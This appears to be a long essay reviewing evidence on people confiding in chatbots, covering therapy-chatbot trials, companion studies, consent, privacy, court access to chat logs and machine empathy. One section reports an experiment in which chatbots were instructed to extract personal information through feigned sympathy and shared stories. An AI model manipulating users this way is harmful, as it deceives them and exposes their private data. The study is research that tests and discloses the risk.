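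| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation also exempts designs already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, as long as the maker doesn't change them significantly. A company that launches an emotion detector before then could keep selling it.

The definition also leaves out emotions inferred from words alone. A program that infers sadness from a transcript uses no biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply to it, even at work. SimSensei's camera and voice analysis would fall under the definition if they inferred emotions, but its tone classifier would not, because it scores only the words. Mind Companion's language model would also fall outside the definition, because it scores sadness and fear from the transcript.

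## Whether confiding in a machine helps the person

Whether confiding in a machine helps someone depends on the kind of help they need. Some of the benefit of confiding may come from putting a trouble into words, which a person can do alone with a notebook, and some may come from feeling understood. People who are ill may also need treatment, such as learning to handle the thoughts that keep depression going.

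Putting thoughts into words seems to help people. Frattaroli's meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies, cited in *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, found that disclosing thoughts had a positive effect on well-being. Since people can write the same thoughts on paper, a machine has no obvious advantage beyond asking the question.

The reply also affects whether confiding helps. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (2014), a reply that suggested a new way of looking at the event reduced people's distress, while a comforting reply had about the same effect as saying nothing. People felt slightly closer to the person who comforted them (2.73 against 2.28), though the difference could be chance. So people can feel cared for without feeling less distressed. Ellie's "I'm sorry" is a comforting reply.

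A person can feel understood by a listener that doesn't understand them. In the theory that *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots, closeness grows when a reply makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for, so it depends on the speaker's impression. A 47-year-old ChatGPT user in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* recalled, "It felt good, even though I wasn't talking to a human." The students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues also felt close to a partner whose answers a language model had written.

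### Ho, Hancock and Miner's experiment

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner of Stanford University tested whether the benefit of confiding depends on whether people think they are talking to a chatbot or a person. In theory, a chatbot might help more because people can admit things to it without fear, or a person might help more because only a person can truly understand. The two might also help equally if people respond socially to computers out of habit, as Nass and Moon argued.

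The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that they would chat with either a person or a chatbot. A person typed every reply in both groups because, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, chatbots were not yet good enough at responding to emotional disclosure. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either their feelings about something that worried them or their schedule for the day. According to the summary on the website *Self Disclosure*, the online chats lasted 25 minutes, and the person typing did not know whether the participant expected a person or a chatbot. That person gave supportive replies and encouraged participants to say more in the emotional chats, and showed friendly interest in the chats about schedules.

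Afterward, participants rated how they felt and how warm their partner had been. People who feel secure about themselves tend to be less defensive about unwelcome news, so the team also measured security indirectly. The participants, who were students, read an article warning that sleeping less than nine hours a night harms thinking at their age, then said how important they considered sleep and how likely they were to change their habits.

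People who had talked about their feelings felt better and more optimistic than those who had talked about their schedule. They also felt more understood and warmer toward their partner, and were less defensive about changing their sleep habits. The partner's supposed identity made no significant difference to these effects or to how much people disclosed.

The researchers called the benefits equivalent, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The study had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or about 49 under each label, so it could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation. It also had no group that wrote about their feelings without getting a reply, so the benefit could have come from the writing, the supportive replies, or both.

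The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the label "chatbot" doesn't make a good reply less helpful in the short term. This had limited practical value in 2018, because real chatbots couldn't write such replies. Language models now can, at least judging by the ratings professionals gave GPT-5.2's replies in Kamber and colleagues' test.

In doctoral research titled *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, Ho (2018) varied the chat partner's supposed identity and whether the replies validated the speaker's feelings or dismissed them. Only the replies affected people's immediate reactions, but the partner's supposed identity affected what people disclosed and their later well-being. Equal relief at the end of a chat is therefore weak evidence of equal benefit afterward.

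### Less fear, less trust

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), Croes and colleagues examined whether confiding brings relief. In their experiment, 286 participants disclosed to either a human or a chatbot, and the partner showed either a lot of empathy or little.

In one study, people reported disclosing equally intimate things to a human and a chatbot. They feared the chatbot's judgment less but trusted the human more. This fits the idea that people weigh the risk of being judged against their wish for a listener. If a chatbot reduces both, people may be about as willing to confide in it as in a human. Of the factors measured, only how anonymous people felt directly affected how intimate their disclosures were.

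This comparison had around 143 people in each group, which makes it much more sensitive than Ho's, though participants rated the intimacy of their own disclosures. For well-being, the difference in trust may matter more than the equal intimacy. People can benefit from expressing themselves to a listener they don't trust, but they may be less willing to take its advice or believe its sympathy.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

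A person can feel better after a conversation without recovering from depression. To find out whether chatbots treat illness, researchers have to give some patients a chatbot and others none, then compare the two groups' symptoms weeks later.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that writes its own replies and was trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes 210 adults, recruited through ads on Meta's platforms, who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned them either to use Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, or to a waiting list.

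Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Therabot users sent it 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it, roughly the length of eight 45-minute therapy sessions. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group. This figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean, since people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad. If symptoms in the waiting-list group fell by a hypothetical 20%, Therabot's contribution would be closer to 31 percentage points than 51.

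A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because the people on it know they are getting nothing yet, which may discourage them, and they rate their own symptoms. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, pointed out in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that they were free to try other therapy in the meantime, which would make it harder for Therabot to outperform the waiting list. But the trial can't show whether Therabot helped more than a self-help book or six hours of friendly conversation. Heinz and colleagues recommend comparing it with an active alternative and with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

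Several meta-analyses combine trials of this kind. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled trials published before the end of May 2025. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers programs that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change habits. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarizes an analysis of generative AI, which composes its own replies. Positive numbers in the table show how many standard deviations lower symptoms were in the chatbot group, and the brackets give the plausible range.

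| Trials combined | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots for depression (11 trials) | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | – |
| CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Generative AI (20 trials) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The chatbots probably reduce depression a little, but nobody has shown that they reduce anxiety. The effect size of 0.21 for depression means the average person with a chatbot is less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group. This estimate is uncertain because a more cautious calculation widened its range to include zero, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

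Huang and colleagues' larger average is no more certain. They rated the certainty of their own evidence as very low and estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting could range from 0.58 in the wrong direction to 1.50 in the right one. They also report a p-value of 0.01, which is inconsistent with that range because the range includes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.10.

One trial, of the chatbot Woebot, distorts the average. Huang and colleagues give its effect size as 3.30, which would mean that nearly every Woebot user ended up less depressed than the average person in the comparison group. That is hard to believe of any talking treatment. One possible cause is a standard error entered in place of a standard deviation, which would inflate the result about fivefold in groups of 31 and 25 people. When the team left this trial out, the remaining results agreed much better.

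The longest study, Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026), reports that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. Some of the mothers may have made little use of the chatbot, though, or had few symptoms to reduce.

### Did the confiding cause the improvement?

None of this shows that people improved because they confided. The Therabot trial compared people who had the chatbot with people who did not, and the chatbot offered exercises, reminders and sympathy as well as a chance to confide.

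Huang and colleagues came closest to answering this question. Two reviewers read the published description of each chatbot and rated how strongly the chatbot encouraged users to share personal experiences or emotions. In trials of chatbots that strongly encouraged this, the effect size for depression was 0.28, with a range that included zero. In the other trials it was 0.52. Taken at face value, these results indicate that encouraging disclosure did not help and may have made the chatbots less effective.

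The comparison can't support a strong conclusion. The two sets of chatbots also differed in their methods and users, and their ranges overlap widely. The Woebot trial probably belongs to the second set, whose results varied more, and would have raised that set's average. Most importantly, the reviewers rated how much each chatbot encouraged disclosure, based on its description in an article, and did not measure what people disclosed.

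A proper test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot that teach the same exercises. One version would first invite people to talk about what had happened to them, and the other would go straight to the exercises. Researchers would measure disclosure in the first weeks and symptoms later, then check whether people who confided more because of the invitation also recovered more.

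The evidence that a chatbot's sympathy helps people is slightly stronger than the evidence that disclosure does, mainly because sympathy keeps people in treatment. In trials of the more emotionally responsive chatbots, the odds of finishing the program were about three times as high with the chatbot as in the comparison group. In the other trials, the odds were about the same in both groups. The effect on depression was also larger with responsive chatbots (0.63 versus 0.42), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

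Comparing a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one would help to separate the effects of treatment from those of conversation. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot that used solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The design suits the question, but a pilot with about 60 people in each group would usually miss a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Yesil's summary reports that people felt no stronger a bond with generative AI than with other conversational programs.

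### A year with a companion

Most people who confide in chatbots do so outside trials, and many use programs that were not designed for therapy. The two studies of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence about these users.

In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, heavier chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being. But people who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 standard deviations lower, and this gap was about 0.38 wider for each additional standard deviation of disclosure. The survey did not establish whether the lower well-being or the confiding came first.

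For *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, several of the same researchers questioned 1,182 users, and again about a year later. This let them account for users' earlier well-being, so the result could not simply reflect people who were unhappy at the start staying unhappy.

With that adjustment, initial disclosure had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (−0.04 standard deviations, p = 0.37). But people who disclosed more at the start tended to disclose more a year later, and those who disclosed more at that point had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was −0.02 and only just significant (p = 0.048).

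They also tested whether chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, each additional standard deviation of disclosure to chatbots went with 0.15 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the path:

−0.15 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone who confided two standard deviations more than average would be about 0.04 standard deviations lower in well-being through reduced in-person interaction, a difference too small to notice in daily life. The abstract describes the links with well-being as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but this doesn't match the published figures for disclosure. The part that in-person interaction leaves unexplained was −0.05, more than twice the part it explains, although it was not statistically significant.

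The order of events is also unclear, because the second survey measured confiding, time with people and well-being together. For example, a woman whose marriage ended between the two surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and start confiding in a chatbot. Her answers would fit the displacement theory even though the chatbot didn't cause her to see fewer people or feel worse. Only 439 of the 1,182 users (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but users who had become very unhappy, or who were happy and had lost interest, may have been the least likely to reply.

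An experiment avoids these problems by deciding at random who gets the chatbot, but the published experiments with companions have been short. According to *Living with AI Companions*, some studies, including one by De Freitas and colleagues (2026), suggest that companions can reduce loneliness. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, an animated character that showed empathy left people in a better mood than a control condition did after a task that made them feel left out. This is good evidence that a sympathetic program can briefly improve someone's mood after a bad experience, but it doesn't show whether using one for a year leaves someone with fewer friends.

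Researchers could run a long trial without pushing lonely people toward a chatbot. They could pay a random half of existing users to stop for three months, then check whether those users spent more time with other people or only lost a source of comfort. This would measure the effect of stopping among people willing to stop, which is not quite the same as the effect of having started.

### A way to human help, or a replacement for it

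A program that does little by itself could still do a lot of good by directing people to someone who can help, and a pleasant one could do harm by keeping them from seeking that help.

Lee's chatbot, which introduces a mental health professional into the conversation, is an attempt to build the first kind. After sharing things with the professional, people went on confiding in the chatbot as deeply as before, so the prospect of a human reader did not deter them. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis adds little further evidence, because the small effect it found on health outcomes, which included readiness to open up to a professional, depended on the experiment with Lee's chatbot.

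In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They could respond to what those participants had told the chatbot only because researchers were watching. The trial's main outcomes were symptoms, use, satisfaction and the bond with the chatbot, none of which shows whether people went on to see a therapist.

The evidence that chatbots replace people comes mostly from the companion studies. In the 2025 survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. If the chatbots made up for missing friends, having few friends should matter less to people who used them this way, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of that. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey a year later, the number who described them as some kind of companion had risen from 173 to 217.

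Other findings from the same follow-up point the other way. People who confided more at the start did not use chatbots more intensively or more for companionship a year later, so confiding alone doesn't seem to lead to heavier use. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

Individual accounts can support either view. One 20-year-old man told researchers studying ChatGPT users that he had opened up more about his father's death because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". He may have told ChatGPT things he would otherwise have told nobody, or things his family would have been glad to hear.

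How much it matters if chatbots replace therapists depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 100 depressed people would see a therapist and improve by 0.8 standard deviations, while the other 70 would get no help. A chatbot that improves symptoms by 0.2 would give those 70 people a total gain of 14, while each patient who switched from the therapist to the chatbot would lose 0.6. The losses would exceed the gains only if at least 24 of the 30 patients switched.

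If benefits and harms are added together, even a weak chatbot does good overall where therapists are scarce, unless people very often use it instead of seeing one. But in that total, a small relief for many people can outweigh a large loss to a few. The people who would otherwise have seen a therapist are probably more seriously ill, and some of them would be in danger without one. The deaths that have led families to sue chatbot companies would barely change the average benefit.

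## Consent and privacy: who receives what is told

A therapist has to keep what patients say confidential, apart from a few exceptions such as a serious threat to someone's life. Most people who confide in a program have no comparable promise. Many of them speak freely because nobody seems to be listening, and the same feeling may keep them from asking where their words go. This is the basis of an argument for stronger protection:

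1. People tell a machine more partly because they feel that nobody is observing them.
2. In practice, a clinic, company or employer often receives the record.
3. If people disclose something because they are mistaken about who will receive it, their consent is defective.
4. Anyone who collects such disclosures therefore owes people more than a standard consent form.

Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that if people have a false sense of privacy at a computer, computers provide "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information". Older methods, such as lie detectors and telephone interviews, were difficult or expensive. Weisband and Kiesler expected researchers, therapists, marketers and website developers to find the new method tempting, and pointed out that the American Psychological Association's research guidelines had no rules on obtaining consent by computer.

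### Feeling unobserved and being mistaken

The SimSensei experiment is fairly good evidence that people are less guarded when they think nobody is watching. But a person can feel unobserved without believing anything false. A man who knows that a nurse will read his answers tomorrow may still find it easier to give them in an empty room, as the sealed envelopes in drug-use surveys suggest. His consent is sound because he is not mistaken about who will read his answers.

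Some people assume that a program keeps secrets safer than a person would, a belief that is part of the machine heuristic. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites evidence that this belief makes people more willing to confide in a chatbot. Whether the belief is true depends on the company that runs the program.

The SimSensei experiment can't show how many participants were mistaken in this way, because the team checked who participants thought was controlling Ellie, not who they thought would see the recording. According to Abrams, a human researcher later analyzed the videos, whatever participants had been told about Ellie. So even the participants who were right that nobody was listening during the session had their recordings watched afterward.

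A mistake makes consent defective if the person would have decided differently without it, and it is worse if the other party knows about the mistake and benefits from it. A patient can validly agree to an operation without understanding how the anesthetic works. But if a woman describes her drinking to a wellness program because she thinks only the program will know, and her employer gets a report, she has not agreed to tell her employer.

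If people disclose more because they feel a conversation is private, an operator who leaves a false belief about privacy uncorrected profits directly from it. People also routinely accept privacy policies without reading them, and few of us think this invalidates everything they agree to, but a shop doesn't usually make its money from what customers misunderstand about privacy.

An operator should clearly notify people who will receive what they say, even if it worries that the notice will make them guarded again. The program loses almost nothing if people stay open, and if they don't, its advantage depended on a misunderstanding and the operator had no right to it.

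### When the chatbot names a reader

An experiment in Lee's (2021) *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* comes close to testing such a notice. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan chatted with a chatbot every day about their mood and every other day about sensitive subjects. Lee told them at the start that the research team would see the conversations. The chatbot then introduced a psychiatrist, Dr. Yamamoto, showed the students their earlier answers to the sensitive questions, and asked whether they would share them with him. Students could edit an answer first or refuse.

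Lee had randomly assigned the students to a chatbot that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about itself.

| Chatbot's disclosures about itself | Answers shared with the doctor | Answers shortened first | Answers clarified or extended first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.67% | 19% | 8% |
| Few | 91.38% | 8% | 10% |
| Many | 92.96% | 6.03% | 14% |

The students shared nearly everything, but some removed the details a psychiatrist would most want to know. One woman told the chatbot that an ex-boyfriend had sexually abused her, how frightened she had been, and that she had finally left him, but she sent the doctor only the fact of the abuse. The percentages of edited answers are uncertain, because Lee also writes that students changed only around 10% of the answers they shared.

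The students confided as deeply in their daily journals after they learned about the doctor as before, but this is weak evidence that people don't mind a named reader, because the chatbot asked no new sensitive questions in the final week, each group had only 15 or 16 students, and Lee had excluded anyone in serious distress.

Six of the 16 students whose chatbot talked most about itself said they were surprised when it asked them to share their answers. One had disclosed many secrets because "I thought the conversation was only between the chatbot and me". She had been told that the researchers would read the conversation, but three weeks of friendly exchanges seem to have made her forget.

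Weisband and Kiesler doubted that stronger wording would solve this problem. They suggested that people get used to warnings, and cited an earlier finding that computer scientists, who presumably know the risks best, disclosed more than other people on a computer form. They also described an experiment in which people disclosed less to a talking face on the screen than to a text-only program. A face may remind people of an audience better than legal text does, but designers who want people to open up would see that as a drawback.

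Lee's procedure is a better way to ask for consent than a form signed beforehand. The students saw exactly what they had said, knew who would read it, and could change or withhold it. People who sign a form beforehand agree to share things they haven't said yet. But the research team already had every original answer. To avoid this, a clinic would have to keep the conversation from everyone until the patient released it.

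### Who can read a chatbot conversation in 2026

A clinic can choose such a procedure, but most people who confide in a virtual agent now do so at home, with a general-purpose chatbot. The table compares their position in the United States with that of a therapist's patient.

| | Licensed therapist | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal health privacy law | Usually applies | Usually does not apply |
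| Legal privilege | Yes, with exceptions | Courts have not recognized any |
| Training AI models on what people say | Not part of ordinary therapy | Often the default, with a way to opt out |
| Advertising based on what people say | Needs the patient's written permission | Depends mainly on the company's policy |

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. If a hospital used Ellie, HIPAA would protect the recording, but it generally wouldn't protect the same words if the patient typed them into a chatbot at home. European data protection law gives health information special protection whoever holds it, so the difference between a hospital and a technology company is smaller in Europe.

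Privilege is a rule that lets people keep certain conversations out of court. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) point out in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* that it covers therapy notes but not chatbot transcripts. A New York case tested the equivalent rule for lawyers. Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* that in February a federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over defense notes he had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

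NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, summarizes the reasons. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, not at his lawyers' request, and the provider's terms allowed it to disclose data in response to legal demands or in a dispute. The case did not involve therapy, but similar reasoning would probably defeat a claim of confidentiality by someone who used a chatbot as a therapist, since the chatbot has no license and the terms, which few users read, are much the same.

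Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* for The Washington Post, counted 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The number of investigations that used such logs is probably higher, because police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave government agencies data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as a year earlier, though still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

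The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that in many of these cases, police or an opposing party found the conversations on the user's own device. A company's privacy policy does not protect against that. A therapist's notes don't carry the same risk because they are not on the patient's phone.

Users may be wrong to believe that nobody is listening as they talk. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and sends some to human reviewers, who report users to the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Therapists also break confidentiality when someone is in danger, but they normally explain this at the first session.

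Courts can also override a company's promises. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT conversations, despite its privacy policies. The order ended that September, but in January 2026 another judge upheld a demand for 20 million randomly chosen conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the lawsuit. Even someone who had read the policy carefully before confiding in ChatGPT would have been wrong about what would happen to the conversation.

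The Canadian Press reported on 5 December that a U.S. judge had ordered the public release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, over the objections of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over the shooting, which killed eight people in February.

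Altman has argued that the law should protect conversations with AI much as it protects those with a lawyer. This protection would help people like the woman in Lee's study. It could also hide how a chatbot responded to someone dangerous or suicidal, which families need to know if they sue. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by giving the right to withhold these conversations to the user, as in therapy, and not to the company.

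More people will have their conversations used for training than read in court. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) note in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* that ChatGPT trains on users' conversations by default, and that many users don't know they can opt out or don't understand how opting out works. A model can memorize parts of its training data, so a rare personal detail could conceivably appear in a reply to a stranger.

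Whether a company uses conversations for advertising depends mostly on its own rules. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see, except on sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. That exception works only if the software recognizes the subject correctly. "I haven't slept properly since the divorce" is about health, but a program might classify it as about mattresses or relationships.

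Employers have the easiest access to a conversation because they often own the computer. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler wrote that many organizations considered anything on their computers to be theirs. They mentioned six assistants at a talent agency who lost their jobs after an administrator mistakenly received their candid emails about their bosses. A worker who confides in a chatbot through a company account takes a similar risk.

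### Soldiers and their screening results

SimSensei was developed with military money. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Army funded the 2014 study, as Abrams reports, and the team later tested Ellie on service members and veterans. For soldiers, the employer, the health service and the research funder are all parts of one organization.

Soldiers have good reason to care who sees their answers. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner and his colleagues compared one infantry brigade's official post-deployment assessment with an anonymous survey given at the same time, which 1,712 soldiers completed. Soldiers were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems on the anonymous survey as on the official form. About one in five of those who screened positive said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. Warner told Fox News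 there was concern about how seeking help would affect their careers. Almost a third of the soldiers invited did not take the anonymous survey, and those with symptoms may have been more willing to take part, so the true difference could be smaller.

If soldiers withhold symptoms because they fear the record, replacing the form with Ellie won't help much unless the record also changes. The service members who told Ellie about more symptoms in 2017 had been promised confidentiality. If the Army used her for the official assessment, their answers would go to the same place as answers on the form do now, and a soldier who understood this might tell her no more than they would write on the form.

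When screening is anonymous, nobody can follow up with a soldier who reports symptoms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 soldiers in a brigade have PTSD. On an official form, 30 admit to symptoms and 60% of those reach a clinician, so 18 get help. On an anonymous form, 80 admit to symptoms but only 20% of those seek help on their own, so 16 get it. Suppose instead that Ellie shows the result only to the soldier and offers an appointment with a clinician down the hall. If 80 admit to symptoms and 40% of those accept, 32 get help.

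Some evidence supports the last arrangement. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* cites an earlier study by Warner in which more soldiers entered care when a professional saw them immediately after screening than when they only got a referral elsewhere. In the same article, the psychiatrist Elspeth Ritchie points out that a separate mental health waiting room reveals a soldier's diagnosis even if the file stays private. Distrust can also remain when people answer anonymously. In a British military survey, *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, about a quarter of respondents thought a mental health visit would not stay confidential, whether they had answered anonymously (26.0%) or not (24.7%).

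The soldier should therefore see the results first, and then a clinician outside the chain of command if the soldier agrees. Commanders need to know how many people in a unit are struggling, but they rarely need names. The strongest objection to withholding names is that a commander may unknowingly put others at risk by letting a seriously ill soldier handle weapons or fly aircraft. A short list of exceptions for immediate danger can deal with this risk if Ellie explains the list before her first personal question. A long or vague list would bring back the fear that made soldiers lie on the form.

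The recording needs stricter limits than the answers because a soldier can control his words more easily than his voice. The clinic should ask separately for consent to have software look for distress in his face and voice, since agreeing to answer questions does not imply agreeing to that. European law would not require this, because the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

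### Chatbots that set out to collect personal information

A hospital or an army has some reason to help the person who confides in its chatbot, but a hostile operator could build one purely to collect information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this would work in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to seek personal information. Some of the information-seeking chatbots asked directly, some first helped with the user's request, and some were reciprocal, offering sympathy and stories of similar experiences. The researchers told participants the full purpose afterward and let them withdraw their data.

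All three kinds of chatbot got significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. The two that asked more directly got more than the reciprocal one. But people found the reciprocal chatbot less of a privacy risk than the direct ones, trusted it about as much as the ordinary one, and were no more likely to say they had given it false information. One person who had used a direct chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, though a few people found its stories inauthentic.

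The researchers checked some of these reports against the profiles that participants had given the recruitment website and confirmed 40 cases of false information, of which 33 involved the blunt chatbots, four the reciprocal one and three the ordinary one. The social strategy, which Zhan and colleagues call the most effective, did not collect the most information, but it may be the most effective for a collector who needs accurate information and doesn't want people to become suspicious.

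This result weakens the argument that ordinary consent works because people can hold back when something feels wrong. Participants protected themselves from the blunt chatbots by inventing names and giving vague locations, but the sympathetic chatbot didn't set off that reaction. Counseling-style agents have good reasons to use the same sympathy and reciprocity, so users can't tell from the conversation whether the operator's reasons are good.

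The experiment involved fairly harmless information, most often age, hobbies and country, from paid participants who had signed up for a study. People might be more careful with a secret. On the other hand, the chatbots ran on small or older models, and the largest of the three got significantly more information than the others. Only 24% of participants filled in any part of an optional form that promised a more personalized chat, while more than 90% disclosed something to the chatbots that sought information.

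### Warnings inside the conversation

Some researchers have tried putting privacy notices in the chat, since people forget a notice they saw weeks earlier. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built a copy of ChatGPT with a privacy panel that opened when someone tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. The user could delete each detail, replace it with a false one or make it vaguer, or send the message unchanged. The panel also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings, and answers to common privacy questions.

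Ten computer science students did everyday tasks such as summarizing documents and drafting emails, once without the panel and once with it. At least a week before the tasks and a week after, they described in their own words how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. Before the tasks, three mentioned masking individual details, and afterward all ten did. But the number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one, and only two mentioned turning off the chatbot's memory. The students seem to have learned what the panel had them practice, but little about what happens to a message after they send it.

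The study had ten students and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the panel and how much from answering the same questions twice. The students were also handling other people's details in made-up documents rather than confiding their own. One had written beforehand that she shared "insecurities and fears" with ChatGPT that she would find hard to tell a close friend.

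The panel would not have helped her, because its software looked for six kinds of identifying detail, and a sentence such as "I tried to kill myself last year" contains none of them. Masking names also gives little protection to someone who is logged in, because the account already identifies them. A panel for people who confide would have to recognize a confession and then, when the person most needs a reply, show them who could read it.

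## Simulated empathy and the care owed to vulnerable users

People usually answer a painful confession with sympathy, and programs have done the same for sixty years. In ELIZA's best-known conversation, partly reprinted in The Independent, a young woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. Ellie has a recording of nearly the same sentence, "I'm sorry to hear that," which Lucas and colleagues list among the ways she built rapport with soldiers.

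Some critics think it is deceptive for a program like Ellie to say "I'm sorry to hear that", whatever happens to the recording afterward. Listeners assume that a person who says this is troubled by the news, but a program isn't troubled by anything. Its designers include the line because they expect people to say more after hearing it. A con man who gets a widow to tell him her secrets by pretending to care about her wrongs her, even if he never uses the secrets. On this view, Ellie's designers do the same thing on a smaller scale.

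### Weizenbaum and Turkle

Weizenbaum worried about pretended sympathy too. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he thought it turned a conversation that might have changed both people into an alienating one. But his main objection to computer therapy was different, and he stated it most plainly after the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

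Weizenbaum's (1976) objection to computer therapy in *A Response to John McCarthy* did not depend on whether a program could "cure" people. He wrote that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses in the process. A surgeon has to keep some psychological distance from a patient to cut into living flesh, but the patient should never be led "to regard himself as a mere object". Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would necessarily have that effect.

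In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked whether it would be immoral to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as medicine requires. He wasn't promoting such a program, and thought it was premature to work on one. He also rejected the comparison with lobotomy, because a treatment that destroys essential parts of someone's personality isn't a cure.

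McCarthy has the better argument about harms that a trial can measure. If patients came to see themselves as faulty machines, researchers could find out by asking them, and Weizenbaum gave no evidence that patients do. But the Therabot trial's main outcomes did not include how people thought about being human, so researchers would not have noticed a change in that. A change in the whole culture would be even harder to detect, because it would also affect the comparison group.

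Another of Weizenbaum's objections has held up better. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his 1972 warning that when people defer to computers, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says". If a user mentions a bereavement and Ellie replies "That's great", the person who wrote the rule for that reply is not there to apologize and may never find out.

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and sociologist at MIT, has made the best-known recent case against machine sympathy. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she argues that a machine "has no stake in the conversation". In her view, nothing hurts it, it has no life in which the user could matter, and it won't care what the user does after the conversation ends. Her new book, reviewed in Cooperman's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), goes further and calls it a deception whenever a program says "I". That seems too strict,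 since a cash machine that displays "I am out of service" misleads nobody.

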